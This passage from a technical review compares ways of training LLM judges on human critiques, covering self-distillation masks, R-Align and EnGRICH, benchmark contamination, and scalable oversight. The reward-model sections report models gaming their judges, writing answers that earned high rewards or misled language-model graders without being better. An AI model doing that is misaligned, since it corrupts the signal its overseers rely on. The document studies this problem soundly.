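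The researchers use entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to describe the remark's effect at each position. Entropy is high when several words are about equally likely and low when one word has nearly all the probability.

entropy shift = entropy of the student's probabilities − entropy of the teacher's

The shift is positive where the remark narrows the teacher's options and negative where it widens them.

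| Effect of the remark | Student: correctness, originality, clarity | Teacher: correctness, originality, clarity | Entropy shift | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrows | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | +0.65 | 0.51 |
| Widens | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | −0.65 | 0.96 |
| Replaces one choice with another | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0 | 2.46 |

In a real case of narrowing, an annotator called an explanation of a legal term "difficult to read". The student spread its probability over several criteria, but the teacher gave "readability" a probability of almost 1. In a case of widening, the student gave "originality" a probability of 0.83 when judging a story. The annotator's remark stressed "factually verifiable" details, and the teacher spread its probability to alternatives such as "correctness" and "fidelity".

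Hong and colleagues think narrowing makes the judge memorize one way of naming a criterion, while widening keeps several suitable criteria available. So they rank the positions in each output by entropy shift and exclude the top 70% from the loss. This mask removes the strongest narrowing, along with many positions where the remark changes little. Their measurements imply that the remaining 30% still produce roughly half of the loss.

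Ranking by entropy can miss positions where the remark replaces one confident choice with another, as in the third row of the table, because the entropy doesn't change. The mask would usually drop that position, even though it has the largest loss of the three.

### Which judgments improve

The researchers trained two Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3, after removing duplicates, and tested them on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. The table gives the average accuracy over the two benchmarks.

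| Training | 4 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 76.14% | 80.31% |
| Self-distillation on all positions | 77.70% | 80.17% |
| Self-distillation with the mask | 79.04% | 82.50% |

For the larger model, plain self-distillation did no better than the outcome reward, but the masked version did 2.2 points better. The larger model's results by category are less even.

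| Category | Outcome reward only | All positions | With the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (RM-Bench) | 74.07% | 76.74% | 80.53% |
| Factuality (RewardBench 2) | 71.79% | 78.53% | 79.16% |
| Focus (RewardBench 2) | 80.00% | 86.26% | 85.66% |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 79.68% | 76.56% | 80.07% |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 95.59% | 94.45% | 95.63% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 87.43% | 81.42% | 84.15% |
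| Safety (RewardBench 2) | 92.44% | 87.33% | 88.44% |

Hong and colleagues call the first three categories subjective because the hard part is deciding which criterion matters most. They include factuality, which seems out of place, arguing that the judge has to put accuracy above persuasive writing. The masked judge gained 5.7 to 7.4 points in these categories. The outcome reward stayed ahead on one of the two mathematics tests and one of the two safety tests. There is little reason to switch from the outcome reward when training a judge that mostly checks calculations.

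Each 30-billion-parameter judge also picked the best of eight pieces of creative writing in a knockout tournament. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the winners with reference texts. The win rate was 55.6% for the outcome-trained judge, 61.2% for plain self-distillation and 63.2% with the mask. The researchers did not train a downstream model.

Human remarks also did better than longer machine-written feedback. For the smaller model, the masked judge's average fell from 79.04% to 77.65% when Hong and colleagues replaced each remark with a checklist written by Claude Opus 4.8. The checklists were on average 7.7 times as long as the remarks, and the researchers suggest that they included criteria that had little to do with the annotator's choice. The judge's instructions also differed slightly between the two versions, which may explain part of the gap.

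None of the judges they trained received a critique reward, so these experiments don't show whether the words work better than a score based on them. The nearest comparison is with the 30-billion-parameter judge from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, which was trained with the product rule. It scored 87.1% on RM-Bench, compared with 87.8% for the masked judge. The product-rule judge scored higher on code (84.4% to 80.1%) and lower on chat (74.9% to 80.5%). Because the two judges started from different versions of Qwen3, the overall gap of 0.7 points isn't enough to tell which training method works better.

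### Testing the mask

Perhaps any mask would have helped simply by reducing the number of training positions. Hong and colleagues tried five others that also left out 70% of the positions.

| Positions left out | 4 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.70% | 80.17% |
| Highest entropy shift (the chosen mask) | 79.04% | 82.50% |
| Lowest entropy shift | 78.35% | 79.23% |
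| Smallest change in entropy, in either direction | 77.73% | 79.73% |
| Random | 77.80% | 79.55% |
| Student most certain | 77.53% | 79.57% |
| Teacher most certain | 77.50% | 78.61% |

The chosen mask performed best with both models, and with the larger model it was the only mask that did better than using every position. This is good evidence that the choice of positions matters.

The explanation for the gain is less certain. If narrowing causes the harm, leaving out the 30% of positions with the highest shift should bring most of the benefit. Doing so raised the larger model's average only from 80.17% to 80.63%, and it lowered the smaller model's from 77.70% to 77.53%. Most of the larger model's gain came when the share left out rose from 50% to 70%, and the remark barely changes the entropy at those additional positions. With the smaller model, training only on the positions with the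 highest shift also beat training on all positions. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### What the remark contributes

A student can improve through self-distillation even if the teacher has no extra information. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics and varied what the teacher was given. Accuracy rose by 3.10 points when the teacher had a polished solution, 1.80 when it had only the problem, and 1.67 when it had the answer to a different problem. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, got a stronger result with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. When the students answered directly, those whose teachers lacked the solution did better than those whose teachers had it,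 by 15 and 9 points respectively.

In those experiments, the teacher worked in a "thinking" mode and the student wrote its training answers with that mode off, so the teacher had an advantage anyway. Hong's student and teacher run in the same mode. Without the remark, their probabilities would be identical and the loss would start at 0, so the learning must come from the remark.

It is less clear which part of the remark does so. HelpSteer3 remarks begin by stating which answer is better, so the teacher may be passing on the preference label as well as the reasons. Hong and colleagues swapped in remarks from other pairs to see how the teacher's criteria changed, and found that the right remark had a clear but modest effect. Where the remark narrowed the choice, the similarity between the teacher's favored criterion and the annotator's was 0.713 with the right remark and 0.647 with a wrong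 one. Where it widened the choice, the figures were 0.646 and 0.610.

They do not report training a judge on swapped remarks or with a teacher that is given only the label. Those two runs would show how much of the improvement comes from the annotator's reasons.

Qiu and Agarwal also found that a teacher can use a solution without recognizing the student's mistake. On problems it had failed 12 times out of 12, their 4-billion-parameter teacher was right 1% of the time without the solution and 64% of the time with it. But when the teachers had to detect errors in partly finished attempts, they caught at most 25.5% of the flawed ones. Similarly, a judge's teacher could steer the critique toward the right verdict without detecting the bad reason in it.

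Hong and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their method. It depends on the quality of the remarks, and a comment such as "Missed some parts" gives the teacher little information. It also does nothing specific to prevent known problems of self-distillation in models that reason at length, such as hallucination and unstable training. The researchers trained only models that answer without reasoning at length, which keeps the judge efficient to run.

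In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found one cause of such problems. A reasoning model used words such as "wait" and "maybe" about 183 times per mathematics problem when it worked alone, but only 9 times when it had the full solution. A student that imitates the confident version learns to express less doubt about its own steps. After self-distillation with full solutions, the model's score on the 2024 AIME fell by about 40%. It fell less when the teacher had only the final write-up, so a remark of one or two sentences may do less harm. Leaving out the positions where the teacher becomes most certain might also help, but Hong and colleagues leave reasoning models to future work.

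### Feedback on code

In the clearest example from Hübotter and colleagues, who did not test judges, a model is asked for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It writes one that includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Once the teacher is given this feedback, its predictions differ from the student's mainly at the few tokens that set the end of the range. On a set of 131 programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% with self-distillation and 41.2% with GRPO.

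They also measured what is lost when feedback becomes a single number. In one version, they averaged the advantages of all the tokens in an answer and gave every token that average. This still beat GRPO, so the feedback was useful even as one number. Giving each token its own advantage did better, and giving one to each of the 100 most likely tokens at every position did best.

The method needs a model that can interpret feedback. It did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Mixing the two kinds of advantage worked better than self-distillation alone for a very small model, but slightly worse for an 8-billion-parameter model. Self-distillation is the better choice when a capable model gets specific feedback on most of its attempts, while an outcome reward is safer when the model is weak or the feedback is vague.

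### Revising after a critique

A model can also use a critique to write a better answer and then learn from that answer. In *Critique-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this when every first attempt at a problem is wrong. The model revises each attempt using a critique of it, and some of the revisions, preferably correct ones, join the first attempts in the GRPO group. The reward is still 1 or 0, but the group may now include a correct answer to reinforce.

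When given a step-by-step critique, a trained model correctly revised its solutions to 55% of the problems it had kept failing. When told only that its solution was wrong, it corrected 7%, and adding the right answer didn't help.

The tests covered eight sets of mathematics, science and general reasoning problems but did not evaluate judges. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.1% with this method and 42.7% with outcome-only training. Of the 4.4-point difference, 3.1 points came from giving extra weight to unusual words in the revised answers, 0.7 from choosing better revisions and 0.6 from adding revisions in the first place.

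Revision suits problems that have many possible answers and that the model can't solve alone. It suits a pairwise judge less well, because a judge that is told its verdict was wrong can just switch to the other answer, as in EnGRICH's second attempts.

### Keeping remarks in the prompt

A developer can also put lessons from the remarks into the judge's prompt without changing its weights. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to read some attempts and the feedback on them, then rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt scores better on a small batch, it joins a pool of candidates for further rewriting. The feedback can include human explanations of a rating. On six tasks, including mathematics and question answering, GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average and used up to 35 times fewer rollouts.

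None of those tasks was judging, where GEPA has worked less well. *AltRA-Test* (2026) measures how well judges agree with human annotators. Across six small open models and two datasets, about moral dilemmas and hate speech, GEPA raised agreement in only 4 of 12 cases. Putting a few examples in the prompt did better than GEPA in 11 of the 12.

Databricks built the *MemAlign* method specifically for judges. In one case, a customer complains about being charged twice, and a support bot correctly explains that one charge will be reversed. The judge approves the reply, but an expert finds it cold and wants it to begin with reassurance. MemAlign turns the expert's remark into a general rule and also stores the case as an example. For each new judgment, it puts all the rules and the five most similar examples into the prompt.

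The company tested the method on judges of correctness, faithfulness to a source, safety, preferences and finer criteria such as humor. With up to 50 examples, it cost about $0.03 and took 40 seconds, compared with $1 to $5 and 9 to 85 minutes for GEPA and two similar methods. On new cases, it did better than those methods on correctness and about as well on the rest.

Databricks also compared remarks with labels on one dataset. Remarks worked slightly better with five or fewer examples, and the gap narrowed as the number of examples grew. Asking experts to explain their judgments may therefore be worthwhile when they have time for only a handful of cases.

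In later work at the company, Nosov, Martinović and colleagues applied MemAlign, with about 50 labeled examples, to judges of data-science notebooks. Error fell by 74% to 89% on the three qualities where the judges had agreed least with experts. Because these were the three worst, the figures overstate the overall improvement. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) applies the same idea to legal experts' remarks, and checks each new rule for conflicts with existing ones before adding it.

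Memory is the better choice when there are only a few dozen remarks, when the developer can't change the model's weights, or when standards change often, since anyone can delete an outdated rule. Self-distillation needs far more remarks, but the finished judge doesn't have to look anything up. MemAlign's search adds 0.8 to 1 second to each judgment. Grading a million outputs to train a downstream model would add about 250 hours of searching, although many searches can run at once.

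## Testing whether the judge has improved

Most of the gains reported for human critiques are between one and seven percentage points, so a flaw in the test could easily produce or hide one. Before trusting such a gain, a developer needs to know that the test pairs were new to the judge and that the judges being compared had the same training apart from the reward. The developer also needs to test the judge's reasons and its effect on a downstream model separately.

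### Removing duplicates

HelpSteer3, the main source of human remarks, contains many duplicates. Hong and colleagues left out its multilingual samples and ties, and found that about 35% of the remaining rows were exact duplicates, with the same conversation and two answers. After they removed the duplicates within each part of the dataset, the validation set, which researchers use for testing, had about 1,553 rows, and about 918 of these (59%) also appeared in the training set.

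A judge may do better on pairs it has already seen. If it is right on 75% of new pairs and 90% of those it has seen, it will score about 84% on this validation set.

Comparing two judges trained on the same rows removes part of the problem, because both benefit from the overlap between the training and test data. The comparison helps less when the test evaluates critiques. Unlike an outcome-only judge, a judge trained with a critique reward has already been rewarded for matching some of the remarks that the test uses as its standard, so the overlap can make the critique reward look more effective than it is.

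Several results depend on HelpSteer3 in this way. In the RM-NLHF paper, Wang and colleagues used the validation set to first test the gated bonus, to produce the training curves that support the gate, and to check MetaRM's accuracy. Li and colleagues used it for both their measures of critique quality. They made sure no pair appeared twice in EnGRICH's training set but describe no check for overlap with the validation set. The rationale consistency scores in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* and some of R-Align's results also come from HelpSteer3 pairs.

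The accuracy results are safer. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* tested verdicts on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and Hong and colleagues used RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. RM-NLHF was tested on seven benchmarks, and leaving out HelpSteer3 lowers the average gain from the critique reward only from 1.9 points to 1.7. EnGRICH's gain is larger on the other benchmarks than on HelpSteer3.

Hong and colleagues used a simple method to remove duplicates. They computed a hash, a short code that depends on the exact text, from each conversation and its two answers. They kept the first row with each code and dropped any validation row whose code also occurred in the training set. This misses copies with an extra space or with the two answers swapped, so a stricter check would standardize the text and try both orders.

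The cleaned validation set has only about 635 rows. For a judge with 75% accuracy, that gives a margin of error of about 3.4 points either way, which is larger than many of the reported gains, so a developer also needs other benchmarks.

### Giving every judge the same training

RM-NLHF's 7-billion-parameter judge beat two published judges with the same base model, RM-R1 and RRM, by 5.8 and 4.5 points on average, but those judges were trained on different data. Wang and colleagues also trained an outcome-only judge on their own data, and it beat RM-R1 and RRM by 4.0 and 2.6 points. More than half of RM-NLHF's lead therefore did not come from the critiques.

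In the same paper, three number-only reward models with 8 billion parameters averaged between 65.7% and 68.7%, while the 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4%. With 32 billion parameters, RM-NLHF reached 73.0%, slightly more than a number-only model with 70 billion (71.8%). The models differ in their training data, so we can't tell from these figures which design is better. Still, the results for the smaller models are a reason to try a number-only model too when choosing a small judge.

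Li and colleagues come closest to an equal comparison. They trained several kinds of judge from the same two base models with the same optimization settings. The table gives the average score over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.91 | 63.10 |
| Outcome reward only | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| Product rule, on a fifth of the data | 65.86 | 66.60 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.25 | 67.21 |
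| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |

RM-NLHF scored 0.3 points higher than the outcome reward on one base model and 0.2 points lower on the other. With test sets of this size, each average has a margin of error of roughly 0.9 points, before counting any variation between training runs. These results show no sign of the 1.9-point gain in the original paper, although six of the seven benchmarks are the same.

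The product rule did no better. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, it had raised scores on RM-Bench by 3.1 and 2.2 points over the outcome reward. In the re-runs, it was 0.2 and 1.4 points behind on that benchmark. But it needs a human remark for every pair, so Li and colleagues could train it on only 12,000 pairs, while the outcome-only judge had 60,000. In one pass over the data, it received about 187 updates, while the outcome-only judge received 937. Nearly matching the outcome reward on Qwen3-4B with so much less data is respectable. Li and colleagues don't report results for an outcome-only judge trained on the same 12,000 pairs, which would show whether the remarks explain this result.

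RM-NLHF had all 60,000 pairs, so a shortage of data doesn't explain its result as easily. Other differences might:

- The original judge started from a reasoning model that averaged only 52.1% before training, which left more room for improvement.
- It learned from 36,255 pairs with remarks. The re-run had 12,000.
- The original training divided each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The re-runs didn't, which gives small differences between critiques less weight.

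The last of these was a setting Li and colleagues chose for EnGRICH. They also had an interest in the outcome because they were presenting a competing method, and researchers usually spend more effort tuning their own. The same is true of the original papers, where each group compared its method with a baseline it had also trained.

The re-runs show that RM-NLHF's advantage can disappear when the model and the settings change, so a developer shouldn't count on it without a trial. But they aren't enough to conclude that the method doesn't work. A group with no method of its own to promote could settle the question by training each judge several times on the same data.

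### Similar accuracy, different reasons

R-Align shows why accuracy isn't enough. From their meta-judge's decisions to accept or reject critiques, Lai and colleagues calculated two scores:

spurious correctness = right verdicts with a rejected critique / all right verdicts

fidelity score = right verdicts with an accepted critique / all verdicts.

The paper compares RRM-32B, a 32-billion-parameter judge trained with reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-14B, a general model not specially trained to judge. The third benchmark in the table, PPE, consists of human preferences between chatbots' answers.

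| Benchmark | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Spurious, RRM-32B | Spurious, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

Accuracy alone would give a developer no reason to choose between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. But on HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave a correct verdict with an accepted critique for only 30.6% of the pairs, compared with 44.5% for Qwen3-14B.

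Lai and colleagues then used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. For every prompt, the judge compared the model's answer with a reference answer written in advance by another model. The reward was +1 if the judge preferred the model's answer and −1 if it didn't. An answer that was much longer than the reference also got −1, so the model couldn't earn a higher reward just by writing more.

The rewards rose steadily in both runs. The model trained with Qwen3-14B's verdicts also improved on outside benchmarks, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B's verdicts collapsed. The second model had learned to write answers that got favorable verdicts from RRM-32B but were no better.

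Comparing these two judges can't establish that bad reasons caused the collapse, because the judges also differ in size and training. Lai and colleagues offer broader evidence from seven judges, calculating how closely each score tracked the average performance of the resulting downstream models. The second and fourth rows below leave out RRM-32B and are calculated from the published scores.

| Correlation with downstream performance | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
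|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all seven judges | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Fidelity score, all seven judges | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Fidelity score, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Fidelity is the better predictor either way. But the claim that accuracy predicts almost nothing depends on a single judge. Among the other six, which all started from Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, accuracy was a fairly good guide. (The published correlations also imply that the model trained with RRM-32B averaged about 54.8 across the benchmarks. That is the lowest of the seven, but slightly above the 53.9 it started from, so the collapse was probably a fall from an earlier peak.)

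### What R-Align's training achieved

Lai and colleagues also trained their own judges with the all-or-nothing rule, under which a right verdict earns nothing if the meta-judge rejects the critique. For the 14-billion-parameter judge, outcome-only training raised the rate of spurious correctness on RewardBench 2 from 20.1% to 29.0%, while the all-or-nothing rule lowered it to 14.6%. On PPE, outcome-only training raised the rate from 36.9% to 45.7%, and the all-or-nothing rule lowered it to 26.9%. Accuracy on PPE was 65.7% with both, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

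They then used each judge to train Qwen3-8B again. The table groups the eight benchmarks by type.

| Judge that supplied the rewards | Science, mathematics and code (4) | Instruction following (1) | Open-ended requests (3) | Mean of all 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 64.2 | 32.0 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
| 8 billion, untrained | 62.8 | 35.0 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| 8 billion, outcome reward | 59.5 | 30.3 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
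| 8 billion, R-Align | 62.5 | 26.9 | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| 14 billion, untrained | 62.6 | 29.6 | 64.4 | 59.1 |
| 14 billion, outcome reward | 61.9 | 31.6 | 65.2 | 59.4 |
| 14 billion, R-Align | 63.4 | 31.6 | 69.5 | 61.7 |

R-Align's judges produced better downstream models than the outcome-only judges, by 2.1 points with the smaller judge and 2.3 with the larger. Compared with no training, outcome-only training made the smaller judge slightly less useful and the larger one only 0.3 points more useful.

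The gains are almost all in the open-ended column, which language models grade. In the first column, which is graded with answer keys or tests, every downstream model did worse than the model it started from, though scores fell less with R-Align's judges than with the outcome-only judges. The smaller R-Align judge also lowered the instruction-following score from 32.0 to 26.9, the worst result in that column.

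### One model as author and grader

R-Align's test of critiques is circular, because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference critiques and graded other critiques against them. When Gemini 3 Pro was itself tested as a judge, its rates of spurious correctness were 5.6%, 1.7% and 1.6% on the three benchmarks, by far the lowest of any model. Yet its verdicts on PPE were right only 62.7% of the time, less often than Qwen3-14B's. Its rates were probably low partly because its critiques resemble the references it wrote.

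The reference critiques for HelpSteer3 summarize what people wrote, but RewardBench 2 and PPE have only labels, so Gemini 3 Pro received each label and had to justify it. It was instructed to fall back on tone, brevity or formatting if the answers didn't differ in substance. If a label was wrong, Gemini still wrote a reference critique justifying it.

To check the grading, people compared 53 of Qwen3-14B's critiques with the references, and Gemini's decisions agreed well with the human ones (an F1 of 0.90). This supports the matching step but doesn't show that the references were right, because the human checkers used them too.

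During training, a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the critiques. But Lai and colleagues chose it because it agreed with Gemini, which had also written the training references. The drop in spurious correctness after R-Align training therefore partly shows that the judges learned to reason like Gemini 3 Pro. The downstream results are more convincing because those benchmarks don't use Gemini's references.

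### Other ways to test the reasons

Comparing judges by the critiques they give with correct verdicts can mislead when the judges are right about different pairs. Suppose judge X gets only the easy pairs right and explains them well, while judge Y does the same but also gets some hard pairs right and explains those poorly. Judge Y will have the lower average critique score, although it is the better judge. Li and colleagues avoid this with Common Correct F1, which uses only the pairs that every judge in the comparison got right. GPT-5.5 splits each critique into claims and matches them one to one with the points in the human critique.

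On this measure, removing EnGRICH's critique reward lowered the Gemma judge's score from 19.4% to 15.0% and the Qwen judge's from 18.2% to 14.5%. Even with the reward, the judges' critiques overlap little with the human points.

Wang and colleagues also counted the different adjectives and verbs in each judge's critiques, and found 4,436 in RM-NLHF's and 1,633 in the outcome-only judge's. RM-NLHF's critiques used "unusable" and "incorrect" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. Counting words is an easy way to notice that a judge is repeating stock praise. It doesn't show that the criticism is deserved, since a judge could just as easily repeat stock complaints.

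A more practical test is whether another model can use the critique. In the RM-NLHF paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro revised answers, with instructions to change only what the critique asked for. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming tasks, its revised programs passed the tests for 87.2% of the tasks when it used RM-NLHF's critiques and 82.3% when it used the outcome-only judge's. On mathematics, the figures were 68.4% and 67.0%. RM-NLHF chose the answers to revise in both cases, so the difference comes from the critiques.

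### Choosing answers and training on them

Having a judge pick the best of several answers takes less compute than training a model, and it can show that a judge is bad. Wang and colleagues tried this on HumanEval+, where the base model solved 77.1% of the problems.

| Answers to choose from | Outcome-only judge | RM-NLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| 4 | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| 8 | 75.0% | 86.0% |

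Even with two answers, the outcome-only judge did slightly worse than a random pick, and its choices got worse as the number of answers grew. The 11-point gap at eight answers amounts to 18 problems. RM-NLHF's advantage with eight answers was much smaller on mathematics (1.6 points) and open-ended requests (0.3 points).

Training a downstream model is a harder test, because the model keeps adapting to the judge. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps with each judge. Both judges compare two answers at a time, so the team ranked the answers to each prompt in a double-elimination tournament, where an answer is out after two losses, and based each answer's reward on its final place.

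Four language models then compared the two downstream models on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult and creative requests. On average, the model trained with RM-NLHF won 52.33% of the comparisons, the one trained with the outcome-only judge won 39.41%, and the rest were ties.

| Grader | RM-NLHF wins | Outcome-only wins |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.7% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-Max (thinking) | 49.5% | 44.0% |
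| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 41.6% |

All four graders preferred the same model, but the margin was about four times as large with Gemini 3 Pro as with Kimi K2.5, so relying on any one grader would have given a misleading idea of the size of the effect. The preferred model also wrote shorter answers, so a bias toward longer answers can't explain its lead.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports a similar experiment with larger models and the product rule. On Arena-Hard's creative writing requests, the downstream model scored 69.1%, compared with 62.0% for the one trained with the outcome-only judge, and the confidence intervals are well apart. On the difficult requests, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, and the intervals overlap. The researchers suggest that creative requests often contain constraints, such as word limits, that an outcome-only judge doesn't check carefully. This fits their finding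 that outcome-only training made the judge's reasons worse on creative writing.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with their re-run judges, all based on Gemma3-12B. They used each judge to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 steps. The first row of the table gives the model's scores before this training, and the other rows give the change in points after training with each judge.

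| Judge that supplied the rewards | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting score) | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Outcome reward only | −1.1 | +0.9 | +4.0 |
| Product rule | −1.3 | +0.6 | +3.6 |
| RM-NLHF | −0.7 | +0.8 | +4.5 |
| EnGRICH | +2.2 | +3.2 | +6.2 |

EnGRICH's judge was the only one that improved the model on all three tests. The IFEval result is especially useful because a program, rather than a judge, checks whether each answer follows the instructions. The other three judges slightly lowered the IFEval score. RM-NLHF and the product rule again did about as well as the outcome reward, without the gains reported in the original papers. The product-rule judge was still the version trained on a fifth of the data.

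The RM-NLHF and EnGRICH experiments both took the downstream model's prompts from HelpSteer3's training set, which was also used to train the judges. The answers were new, but the judges had already been trained on many of the questions. Lai and colleagues took their prompts from a different collection, which is closer to how a developer would use a finished judge.

### When a model learns to exploit its judge

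A model in training will learn to produce whatever its judge rewards, including answers the judge rewards by mistake. In the RRM-32B experiment, the reward kept rising while the answers got worse. Developers therefore can't detect this problem from the reward alone and have to track scores that don't depend on the judge.

Good performance on a fixed benchmark doesn't rule this out. It also doesn't show how often a judge gives every answer in a group the same reward. Ratings reduced that problem in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*.

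Reasoning doesn't make a judge safe to train against, either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained smaller judges on a large model's preferences, then used them to train other models. Models trained with non-reasoning judges soon learned to earn high rewards for poor answers. Those trained with reasoning judges did earn high ratings from the large model, but by learning to write answers that mislead language-model judges. These answers also scored well on Arena-Hard.

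That finding weakens much of the downstream evidence for remarks, because three of the studies rely on Arena-Hard. It doesn't show that their models exploited the grader, and a gain on IFEval would be hard to get that way. But several graders can share the same weakness, so agreement among them isn't enough to show a real improvement. A developer should include some tests with answer keys and have people compare a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

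### Who compared what with what

The table lists the main comparisons with an outcome-only judge. Where a test has two differences, they are for the smaller and larger judge. Each method's developers ran the comparison themselves, except in the two re-runs.

| Source | Method compared with the outcome reward | Test | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (RM-NLHF) | Gated bonus with MetaRM | Accuracy, 7 benchmarks | +1.9 |
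| Wang and colleagues (RM-NLHF) | Gated bonus with MetaRM | Downstream wins, Arena-Hard | +12.9 |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | Product rule | Accuracy, RM-Bench and JudgeBench | +6.1, +4.3 |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | Product rule | Downstream creative writing | +7.1 |
| Lai and colleagues | All-or-nothing rule | Downstream, 8 benchmarks | +2.1, +2.3 |
| Hong and colleagues | Self-distillation with the mask | Accuracy, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 | +2.9, +2.2 |
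| Li and colleagues | EnGRICH | Accuracy, 7 benchmarks | +3.3, +2.9 |
| Li and colleagues | EnGRICH | Downstream IFEval | +3.3 |
| Li and colleagues, re-run | RM-NLHF | Accuracy, 7 benchmarks | +0.3, −0.2 |
| Li and colleagues, re-run | Product rule, on a fifth of the data | Accuracy, 7 benchmarks | −0.1, −0.8 |

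## Grading work that people cannot easily score

Scalable oversight deals with work that people can't grade unaided, such as a long proof, a large program or a report based on hundreds of documents. Someone asked to rate such work from 0 to 100 can do little more than guess. But they may still be able to show that one step is wrong, and another person can check that claim without judging the rest.

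### Checking one claim

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. A user wants a function that opens only files inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's version checks whether the file's path begins with the folder's name. A critic model writes that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass this check. A programmer can confirm this in a minute by trying a file in /safedir2, without knowing whether the rest of the code works.

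*AI safety via debate* (2018) applied debate to a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the person checking it has never seen. Two AI systems argue about the proof until they have narrowed their disagreement to a single inference that the person can check. A written critique that names the faulty step also directs the person to a single inference to check.

Checking alleged errors helps only if it is easier than grading the whole work. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tested this on research-level proofs with one model, gpt-oss-120b. They measured AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen good item above a randomly chosen bad one, where 0.5 is guessing. The model scored 0.68 on whole proofs and 0.90 on specific alleged errors. The comparison isn't strict, because some alleged errors may have been easy to dismiss.

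The full system, OSVerify, provides better evidence. One model searches the whole proof for errors, then searches smaller and smaller parts of it. A second model checks each alleged error, and the system rejects the proof if this model judges any to be real and serious. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones.

| Method | Competition problems | Research-level problems |
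|---|---|---|
| Repeated votes on the whole proof | 38.4% | 35.9% |
| Separate search and check | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| The same, with a trained checker | 89.6% | 62.3% |

Out of 100 invalid competition proofs, experts would have to read about 62 after voting, but only 30 when searching for errors and checking them are separate steps. The alleged errors did not come from people, but a human remark would also give the checker something specific to check.

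A critic may also need less skill than a grader. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model critique a larger one on 60 competition problems. The small model solved only 40% of them itself, but its critiques helped the larger model improve from 71.7% to 75%, a gain of two problems. On a test of following instructions, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1%.

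Some of this gain probably came from having a second attempt, because the model without critiques didn't revise its answers. With 16 attempts per instruction, at least one was right 77.8% of the time without critiques and 90.8% with them. Even when the researchers deliberately chose harmful critiques, the figure was 88.0%. On difficult science questions, though, harmful critiques removed the whole benefit.

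### Three steps out of ten

Suppose an argument has ten steps and fails if any one of them is wrong. A reviewer can reliably check steps 2, 5 and 8, but the other seven use mathematics she doesn't know. Suppose also that half of such arguments are sound, and the rest have one wrong step, which is equally likely to be any of the ten.

| The reviewer's response | What it tells the trainer | Chance that the argument is sound |
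|---|---|---|
| "Step 5 divides by x, which can be 0" | The argument fails, where it fails and why | 0% |
| A rating of 30 | She found an error, or couldn't follow the argument | Unclear |
| A rating of 80 | She found no error and liked the rest | About 59%, if her liking it means nothing |
| Silence, after checking | Steps 2, 5 and 8 are right | 59% |

Out of 1,000 arguments, a reviewer would comment on 150 and say nothing about the other 850, 350 of which contain an error. If the trainer records her silence as approval, 41% of those approvals will be wrong. A judge that correctly finds an error in, say, step 9 of one of those 350 arguments would then lose reward.

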